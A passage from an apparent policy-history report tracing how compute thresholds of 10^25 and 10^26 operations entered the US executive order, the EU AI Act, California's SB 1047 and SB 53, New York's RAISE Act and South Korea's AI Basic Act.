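| Models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | No separate threshold |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Network inside a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
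| Timing of reports | Ongoing | Quarterly |

The words "without sparsity" partly clarified how to count chips by excluding the speed Morrison Foerster had used. But the rule still did not specify a precision, so the threshold could mean about 50,000 H100s at 8 bits or 100,000 at 16 bits.

The threshold of 10^26 operations had become controversial by 2024, partly because California's legislature had put it in a bill. *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press story carried by KSL, includes arguments from opponents and supporters. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if a model that could cure cancer needed that many operations. His objection is stronger against a ban or a licence than against the federal rule, which would have let a company train the model and report it.

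Sara Hooker, who leads Cohere's non-profit research division, argued that there was "no clear scientific support" for using measures of computing power as a proxy for risk. Hooker had earlier co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face thought the metric had been adopted in good faith but was already becoming obsolete, because developers were making smaller models more capable. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws, accepted that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but thought this was a poor reason to do nothing.

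The story also gave the threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*. A cluster that fast would be a million times as fast as the slowest cluster the order required owners to report.

Other objections concerned how companies would react. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists had told Henshall that developers might try to get the same performance while keeping compute just under the threshold, especially if reporting put trade secrets at risk. Morrison Foerster expected the same and compared it with the chips Nvidia had designed to fall just below the export limits. The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia was protecting billions of dollars in sales to China, whereas a developer that stayed below 10^26 would have avoided only paperwork and some disclosure, and might have ended up with a worse model.

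The threshold had little time to prove useful or harmful. In September 2024 KSL reported that no publicly available model met California's proposed test of 10^26 operations and a cost of at least $100 million, though some companies had probably started to build one. The federal duty covered planned training as well as finished models, so officials could have learned about these projects early. Whittlestone and Clark had wanted government monitoring to make this possible. BIS did not publish what companies told it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reports were useful.

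### Revocation

BIS accepted comments on its proposal until 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, and Donald Trump won. He revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. The order had lasted 448 days, and BIS had not issued a final rule.

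Two RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and recommended that Congress consider something more permanent. Cruz's letter quotes their paper. In the week of the signing, Toner had similarly said that the order put "the ball in Congress's court", but Congress did not pass a reporting law.

Biden could issue the order quickly because it needed no vote in Congress. He signed it about six months after Matheny suggested reports under the Defense Production Act, and in that time a bill would probably not have got past its first committee. The order could also leave the details to the Commerce Department and use a temporary threshold until officials had a better one. But because Congress had not voted for the reporting duty, only the president's support kept it in place, and BIS took more than ten months to propose a rule for it. A final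 rule would have been only somewhat harder to remove, since BIS could have stopped enforcing it at once, as it later did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could use it to demand similar reports. The Trump administration itself returned to overseeing the most powerful models. In May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for them because some were unusually good at finding security flaws. Executive Order 14409 followed. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that the order selects models through classified tests rather than by training compute.

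## The European Union's threshold

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI systems according to their uses, so it was unclear how it applied to a model that could write code, translate and answer medical questions. The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Drafts from the last weeks of negotiation used 10^26, which the drafters almost certainly took from President Biden's order.

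### How models entered the Act

The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had to agree on the text. They negotiate in meetings called trilogues, with the Commission present. The Council wanted rules for general-purpose AI systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The Parliament wanted to impose duties on developers of foundation models, whatever products the models were used in. It adopted that position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The first trilogue took place the same day, as a note by the Council of the European Union (2023) records.

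The Parliament's text told a future AI Office to monitor large training runs and publish guidelines on the thresholds for counting a run as large, but it gave no number. Bas quotes the passage in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*. The Parliament therefore had the idea of a threshold for training runs a few weeks before *Frontier AI Regulation* came out in July, although researchers may have suggested it privately.

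Its duties applied to every foundation model. Bas, a researcher at a Spanish-language institute for catastrophic risk, thought they were too vague for the most capable models, and others worried about the burden on small developers. Splitting the models into tiers could address both complaints. On 27 September 2023, The Future Society, a think tank, published *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, a blueprint by Nicolas Moës and Frank Ryan. The blueprint proposed a top tier of about ten providers and the use of training compute as a stand-in for general capability until someone found a better measure.

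Less than a week later, at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, the Commission verbally suggested two tiers. The timing is consistent with influence by The Future Society, but Open Future pointed out in *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023) that the idea resembled one in a paper it had published in July.

Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, negotiated for the governments. In mid-October it circulated a plan with a special category for "very capable" foundation models, to be defined by computing power, and another for widely used systems. The AI company Nyonic (2023) described the plan's unit as operations per second, which measures speed rather than training compute.

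### Resistance from Google and three governments

Google lobbied against the plan. Its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) argues that if two models were trained with the same compute but only one had careful safety testing, they would fall into the same tier despite posing different risks. Google also argued that better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer FLOP, and that a company cannot count a model's users until after release. It preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

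The first argument is weak, because a threshold only selects the models that developers must test, and a careful developer would have little trouble complying. The point about algorithms is stronger, and Anderljung and colleagues had already made it, but Google's example does not support it much. LoRA uses little compute to adapt a model after training, but it does not reduce the compute needed to train one from scratch. Google also conceded that the tests it preferred were not yet "commonly established or defined", and it wanted voluntary codes to settle the details.

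On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). They also wanted no sanctions at first. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, summarised their position as "mandatory self-regulation" and noted that the French developer Mistral had complained loudly about the cost of compliance.

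The Commission circulated a compromise the next day. It kept a special category for models with systemic risk, but offered companies codes of practice as a way to comply.

### From 10^26 to 10^25

The earliest official text known to contain a compute threshold is the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which the Spanish presidency sent to national ambassadors on 28 November. It presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, misprinted as "10~26". It also presumed that a model had a significant market impact if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The article on notification suggests that meeting either test was enough.

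The drafters seem to have copied the American order, signed four weeks earlier. The draft defines a floating-point operation in 35 words that match the order's definition exactly, including the odd phrase "mathematical operation or assignment" and the description of numbers "scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base". Two groups of drafters would not produce that sentence independently. They could both have found it in an older source, but the two texts also share the same power of ten. That match would be weak evidence of copying on its own, but it makes an older source less likely.

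It is less clear who did the copying. The presidency sent the note, but the next leaked draft marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2", so Commission officials probably wrote the earlier text. If their 19 November compromise already contained 10^26, that was the first official use of a number.

Bas's proposal of 10^24 may be older still. The note is undated, but it describes the American order as recent and does not mention the joint paper by France, Germany and Italy, so Bas probably wrote it in November. It also includes estimates from Epoch AI, which make it possible to see what each figure would have covered at the time:

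| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appeared in late 2023 | Models above it in Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Bas's research note | About ten, from seven organisations |
| 10^25 | Leaked draft of 6 December | GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | Presidency note of 28 November | None |

The lower figure first appears in *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a leaked draft of 6 December, the day the final trilogue began. Negotiators had changed several other things in those eight days:

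| | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of high-impact capabilities | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP, "cumulative" |
| 10,000 business users | Separate presumption | Removed from the classification article |
| How the Commission changes the number | Implementing act | Delegated act |
| Two-week deadline for notification | Starts when the model meets the test | Also starts when it becomes known that the model will |
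| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |

The second draft is clearly a revision of the first, because it still refers to capabilities equivalent to "points a) and b)", even though the old point (b), on business users, was gone and the reference was now in the new point (b). The February 2024 text in *Classification of general purpose AI models* (2024) corrects this error.

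Neither draft gives a reason for the new number, but the definition of high-impact capabilities suggests one. It covered capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and GPT-4 was the most advanced model available. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded GPT-4. This mattered less in November, because GPT-4 could probably have qualified through its business users. Once negotiators removed the user test, no existing model would have come under the rules automatically unless they also lowered the compute threshold.

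Consistent with this, the Commission later said in its published questions and answers on the Act that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood such models' capabilities well enough. This explains the choice of 10^25 but not who asked for it. It may plausibly have been the Parliament, which had wanted stricter rules from the start, and the presidency had told ambassadors that it would have to make concessions to the Parliament on delegated acts. France, Germany and Italy had little immediate reason to object, because none of the models in Bas's list came from a company based in the Union and the lower figure therefore placed no burden on European developers at first.

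Negotiators reached a provisional deal on foundation models on 7 December, after a 22-hour session. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* described it as close to the Commission's compromise. They agreed on the whole Act on 8 December, ending what *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes as one of the most heavily lobbied disputes of the negotiations. The next day, the law professor Philipp Hacker objected that the threshold was too high, arguing that even "10^24 FLOP models" had safety and security risks too serious for self-regulation (Hacker, 2023).

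Google's lobbying had mixed results. Negotiators dropped the automatic test based on users, which Google had opposed, but kept the compute test and lowered its threshold tenfold.

### What happens above 10^25

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, which a provider can contest. A model below that threshold can still be subject to the duties.

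Article 52 sets out the procedure:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of the model's meeting the condition, or of learning that it will.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model is an exception because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The burden of proof is on the provider, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, and officials will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold. If they reject the argument, the model counts as having had systemic risk from the moment it met the condition.
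4. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.
5. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk.

The second half of step 1 was one of the additions of 6 December. It works because developers can calculate training compute in advance.

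The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute or estimated cost of training, the kinds of input and output, test results, and the number of users. The November draft's figure of 10,000 business users also appears in the annex. A model with that many is presumed to have wide reach, which is now one consideration among several.

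Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of Article 55, which contains the duties outlined earlier. The evaluation must include documented attempts to make the model misbehave, and the risk assessment must cover development as well as use. Providers must report incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and must protect the hardware as well as the model. Developers who release their models openly are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

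The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Act's recitals provide for changing the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Soon after the deal on the Act was reached, the Commission called the figure an initial threshold, according to techcom.pages.dev's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*.

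### The 2025 guidelines

The Act set a compute threshold for systemic risk but none for the wider category of general-purpose models. Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The Act also did not settle when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties. The AI Office proposed answers to both questions in the spring of 2025 and asked for comments until 22 May.

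The Office's draft would have presumed that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and its training took more than 10^22 FLOP. Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* (2025) quotes the Office as admitting that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Wouter Seinen, a partner at the law firm, called that an understatement and doubted that the Commission could audit the figures.

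Companies disliked parts of the draft too. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry response in the German parliament's lobbying register, accepted compute as the most practical measure for the time being but asked for an alternative based on capabilities. It also wanted the Commission to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 before the duties began in August. The final guidelines, published on 18 July, met some of its requests:

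| Subject | Consultation draft | Industry response | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign that a model is general-purpose | 10^22 FLOP | Add a test based on capabilities | 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or video |
| Compute used to make synthetic training data | Counts | Should not count | Does not count if the data are publicly accessible |
| Systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 FLOP | Raise to 10^26 | 10^25 FLOP |

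The last request was one the guidelines could not grant, since only a delegated act or a new law can change the threshold.

The tenfold increase in the first row, from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, raised the cost of reaching the threshold from about $7,000 to about $70,000 at the 8-bit rental prices given earlier. The draft's lower threshold could have covered models that a university group might train. The increase also made small models less likely to qualify. The Act's recitals suggest that a model with a billion parameters can be general-purpose. By the guidelines' formula, such a model would reach 10^22 FLOP after training on 1.7 trillion tokens, but 10^23 only after about 17 trillion, more than Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

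Comments in the consultation may have prompted the increase, but a single published response does not establish that. Orrick points out that the final text lists more of the models the AI Office examined before it chose 10^23. The increase could therefore have come from the Office's own analysis. The Office also replaced the presumption with a weaker "indicative criterion".

The final guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Orrick describes the draft's test the same way, but Pinsent Masons describes it as a third of the legal thresholds, 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP. The difference matters for large models, because a third of 10^25 is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while a third of the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model is about 1.3 × 10^25, nearly four times as much. The AI Office knew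 of no existing modification that would have met even its draft test for models with systemic risk, and described the rule as forward-looking.

### Researchers inside the institution

In October 2025, the Commission's own science service, the Joint Research Centre, published *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. In it, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined how to measure training compute and how to check what a developer declares. Two of the contributors, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, had co-written *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* in 2022.

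The study suggests comparing an estimate based on hardware with one based on the model's parameters, since a false declaration would have to fit both. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters, which could reveal undeclared training runs. Developers would notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, and officials would review the threshold regularly.

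The study came out three months after the guidelines, so the published version cannot have shaped them. Both cover hardware-based and parameter-based estimates, and in both, some notifications come before training ends. The Commission may have seen drafts, or the guidelines and the study may both have drawn on the older literature. The study's proposal for regular reviews goes further than the Act, which lets the Commission change the threshold but sets no timetable.

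The scientific panel gives researchers a more formal role, because its alerts can lead the Commission to designate a model that falls below 10^25. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Moës also co-wrote The Future Society's 2023 blueprint for compute-based tiers.

### The amendments and enforcement of 2026

In July 2026 the Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law was published on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes, and took effect three days later. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, by 12 to 16 months. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendments, counts 11 changes and finds that none rolled back a duty already in force.

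The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the 10^25 figure unchanged. It gives the Commission several new powers to adopt delegated acts, but none concerns the compute threshold, which the Commission could already change. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a formal review of the figure or of a delegated act to change it.

Some amendments changed how general-purpose models are supervised. According to Mondaq's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*, the AI Office gained sole responsibility for certain systems built on them, for example where one company develops both the model and the system. The Commission lost its power to give a code of practice general legal validity. Providers can still use an approved code to show that they comply, but only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had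 not requested one by October, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's first known inquiries under these powers concern companies' conduct rather than their computing power. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, how these affected the Union, and what the companies have changed in response.

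In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups (including The Future Society), two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Union to build the capacity to check the compute and test results that providers declare. They want this because the Act's strictest duties still depend on the companies' own figures.

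## How the threshold was copied into other laws

Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and a California bill used the same figure. The governor vetoed the bill, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and South Korea later adopted the figure in their own laws. They took it from the order or from one another, so these laws add little to the evidence that research supplied the number.

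### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, 100 days after President Biden signed the order. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists Senators Roth and Stern as coauthors. In California an outside organisation can "sponsor" a bill, which usually means it proposed or helped write the bill. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on catastrophic risks from AI; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

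An analysis by a California State Assembly committee explains which models the bill covered. A model had to meet both of these tests:

- its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- that computation cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

A model made by fine-tuning a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a state body would have set the compute threshold, but the $100 million test would have stayed.

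At the March 2024 rental prices given earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million in 16-bit arithmetic and $69 million in 8-bit. A developer using 8-bit arithmetic could therefore have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. That limit would have risen as computing became cheaper, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a threshold that falls over time.

The bill would have required developers of covered models to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut down models under their control. It would also have imposed duties on companies that supplied the computing power. Most of the public objections to the 10^26 figure described earlier came up while California was debating this bill.

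### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the debate was about whether to select models by their cost and computation or to evaluate their actual risks. He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, in which case the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large systems even when they performed basic functions, and did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

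Researchers, including Sastry and colleagues, had already conceded the point about small models. The complaint about basic functions is less convincing. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophes, and a model that can help someone build a weapon can do so even if most of its customers use it for basic tasks.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a disaster. But he wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he pointed to work under way at the US AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies. He was using unfinished research as a reason to wait, which Weiss had listed in 1979 as one of the uses of research.

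In a joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors called the veto a setback and promised to keep working on legislation. Economic Security California Action said in a separate statement, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), that Newsom had given up the country's most promising chance to put guardrails on AI development.

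### The expert report

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leading experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which released a draft report in March 2025 and, after public comment, a final version on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

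Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, compared several kinds of threshold. They considered compute the most attractive measure of a model's development cost, but thought it worked best alongside other measures. They were wary of thresholds based on general characteristics of the developer, such as its number of employees, because a small company can build a powerful model. They also wanted the state to be able to update its thresholds. The National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists adaptive thresholds among the report's main recommendations, along with transparency and the reporting of harmful incidents.

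None of the report's 23 authors had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, so their qualified support for compute thresholds is stronger evidence that the idea had merit than another paper by the same small group would have been. Their support does not show where California got the number, which had been in SB 1047 a year earlier.

The earlier research reached the group through public comments. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), a response on scope and definitions, links to *Frontier AI Regulation*. The institute defends thresholds as a way to keep rules narrow and proportionate, and points out that governments manage to draw imperfect lines in every other field. It agrees with the group's draft that thresholds would need updating, and warns that numerical ones are especially likely to become obsolete.

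### SB 53

In 2025, Wiener had a narrower AI bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July, a few weeks after the final report, he rewrote it to include the group's findings, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) reports that the law defines a frontier model as one that is trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. California used the words "broad data" despite Anderljung and colleagues' doubts about them.

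The total includes compute used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. SB 1047 had instead set a separate figure for fine-tuning. The new method closes a gap, since developers now put a lot of compute into post-training. It also raises the awkward question of whether the law covers a small company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large model, because the combined total would already be above 10^26.

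The revenue test limits that problem. Under SB 53, the heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A September analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and says the bill seeks to implement the expert report's recommendations.

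Most of the bill is consistent with the report. It requires transparency, has developers report critical safety incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns, all of which the report had supported. The revenue test fits less well. It combines compute with a second measure, as the experts advised, but revenue is a property of the company, the kind of measure they were most doubtful about. The July version had no dollar test, so legislators added this one in the last two months.

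The enacted law adopted a weaker form of the recommendation to keep thresholds up to date. In a California Legislature analysis published before enactment, Wiener credited the report for a provision that let the attorney general adjust the bill's scope as technology changed. Under the enacted law, the state's Department of Technology instead reviews the definitions each year and recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them.

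SB 53 also casts doubt on how much the threshold mattered to the veto. The law uses the same compute figure as SB 1047 and covers only large models, regardless of where they are deployed, so Newsom's objections to the earlier threshold apply to it almost unchanged. The burden on developers changed much more, since they now mainly have to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Newsom also had a report he had commissioned, which may have changed his mind or may have made it easier to sign a bill he would have accepted in this milder form anyway.

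### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before Wiener rewrote SB 53. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. Like SB 1047, it also set a threshold for compute cost.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto the bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes her compromise with the bill's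 sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, in which California's wording replaced much of the text but several of New York's own provisions stayed.

Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They still define frontier models by compute, but they define large frontier developers, the category with the most duties, by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The revenue threshold is $500 million, the same as California's. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the two laws still differ on incident response, disclosure of ownership, penalties and oversight. New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert. The act takes effect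 on 1 January 2027.

Illinois had enacted the third state law on the most advanced models by October 2026.

### South Korea's Act and decree

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump revoked the American order. The Act puts safety duties on systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but leaves the amount to a presidential decree. In September 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT released a draft decree that would set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

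Compute alone does not bring a system under the safety duties. Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, lists three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it represents the state of the art;
- it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a model that passes the threshold is presumed to be covered unless its provider rebuts the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. In South Korea, by contrast, the duties apply only to models that pass the threshold and also meet the law's other conditions.

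A developer that meets all three conditions must run a risk-management programme, update its risk assessments every quarter, and report serious safety incidents to the ministry within 24 hours. It must also report on its initial response within seven days and on the resolution within 15. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is small for companies whose training runs cost tens of millions of dollars. The ministry is generally deferring fines and investigations for at least the first year, except after serious harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

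At the September 2025 briefing, the ministry said no model in the world yet met the compute threshold but it expected some to do so soon, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. When the law took effect, the government still believed that no current model qualified, according to a news report carried in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

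ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) criticised compute thresholds as a blunt obligation and argued for oversight of how systems perform. The ministry had held more than 70 rounds of consultation before it released the draft decree (Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*), and it later said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, and it took effect with the Act the next day (Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*).

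### The laws compared

| Text | Date | Training compute (operations) | Added tests | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | More than 10^26 | None in the interim threshold | Report training, security and test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | More than 10^25 | None, but providers can contest the presumption | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, maintain security | In force |
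| California SB 1047 | Introduced February 2024 | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safeguards against catastrophe, ability to shut models down | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed | December 2025 | More than 10^26 | Compute cost | Safety, transparency and incident reporting | Legislature amended it in March 2026 |
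| New York RAISE Act, as amended | March 2026 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Close to California's, plus disclosure of ownership | Takes effect January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | January 2026 | At least 10^26 | State of the art; widespread and significant impact | Manage risks, report incidents | In force, with most fines deferred |

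### Which texts copied which

The wording shows that California copied its threshold from the order. The order applied to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", and SB 1047 and SB 53 both contain that exact phrase. The phrase is unusual because "computing power" usually means speed, while the figure is a total number of operations. A drafter working from a research paper would more likely have written "FLOP", the unit in *Frontier AI Regulation*. California left out the order's lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

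The rest of SB 53's definition seems to have come from Europe. In June 2023 the European Parliament defined a foundation model as one trained on "broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". SB 53 repeats the last two phrases. The final AI Act replaced "distinctive" with the more natural "distinct", so California's drafters must have used the Parliament's version or something that quoted it. Their definition of a frontier model combines this earlier European wording with words from an order that the president had revoked.

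New York's first version matches the Californian sentence less closely, since it refers to "computational operations". But it combines 10^26 with a test of training cost, which is more distinctive than the number alone, and SB 1047 was the obvious model. The amended version's origin is clear without comparing the wording, because the governor had demanded California's text and the legislature adopted much of it.

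South Korea adopted the number with different wording. Its decree counts cumulative floating-point operations, does not mention integers, and applies at 10^26 as well as above it. *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, an English version of the Ministry of Science and ICT's November 2025 press release, says that the ministry considered "overseas regulatory trends". It gives the American 10^26 standard as its example and cites California's law and the European Union's lower figure in a note. Asia Business Daily had earlier traced the number to an American national security memorandum, but the 2023 order seems a likelier original source, since it had made the figure the American standard.

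The ministry probably used California's law as a supporting example rather than as the source of its figure. It had presented the figure by 17 September 2025, twelve days before Newsom signed SB 53, although SB 1047 and the draft of SB 53 were already public. The ministry could cite the law in November to show that an American jurisdiction still used a number that the federal government had abandoned.

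South Korea's choice of figure looks more like competition for AI business, with some imitation of the United States, than learning from results. Of the two foreign figures available, the ministry picked the one that would cover fewer models, and it described its approach as promoting the industry rather than regulating it. It cannot have chosen the figure because it had worked well elsewhere, since the American duty had lasted less than fifteen months, California's had not begun, and the European Commission could not yet enforce its own.

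Six of the seven texts in the table that contain a compute threshold use 10^26. The number in all the later ones traces back to the order, so the six texts do not represent six separate judgements that it was the right threshold. Whether the order's drafters took the number from research or chose it only because it was the next power of ten above GPT-4, their reasoning indirectly shaped the laws of two American states and South Korea.

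### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump's revocation did not affect the state laws. In December 2025, he issued a separate executive order aimed at challenging state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so the administration needs a court or Congress to undo one. The privacy group EPIC has since opposed every federal move to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

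The most detailed attempt in Congress came on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have been obvious targets because both regulate developers. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)), and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

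As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law to override the state laws. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. The drafters of that standard would have to decide whether to keep the 10^26 threshold, which the states copied from a federal order.

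## Tracking chips and identifying cloud customers

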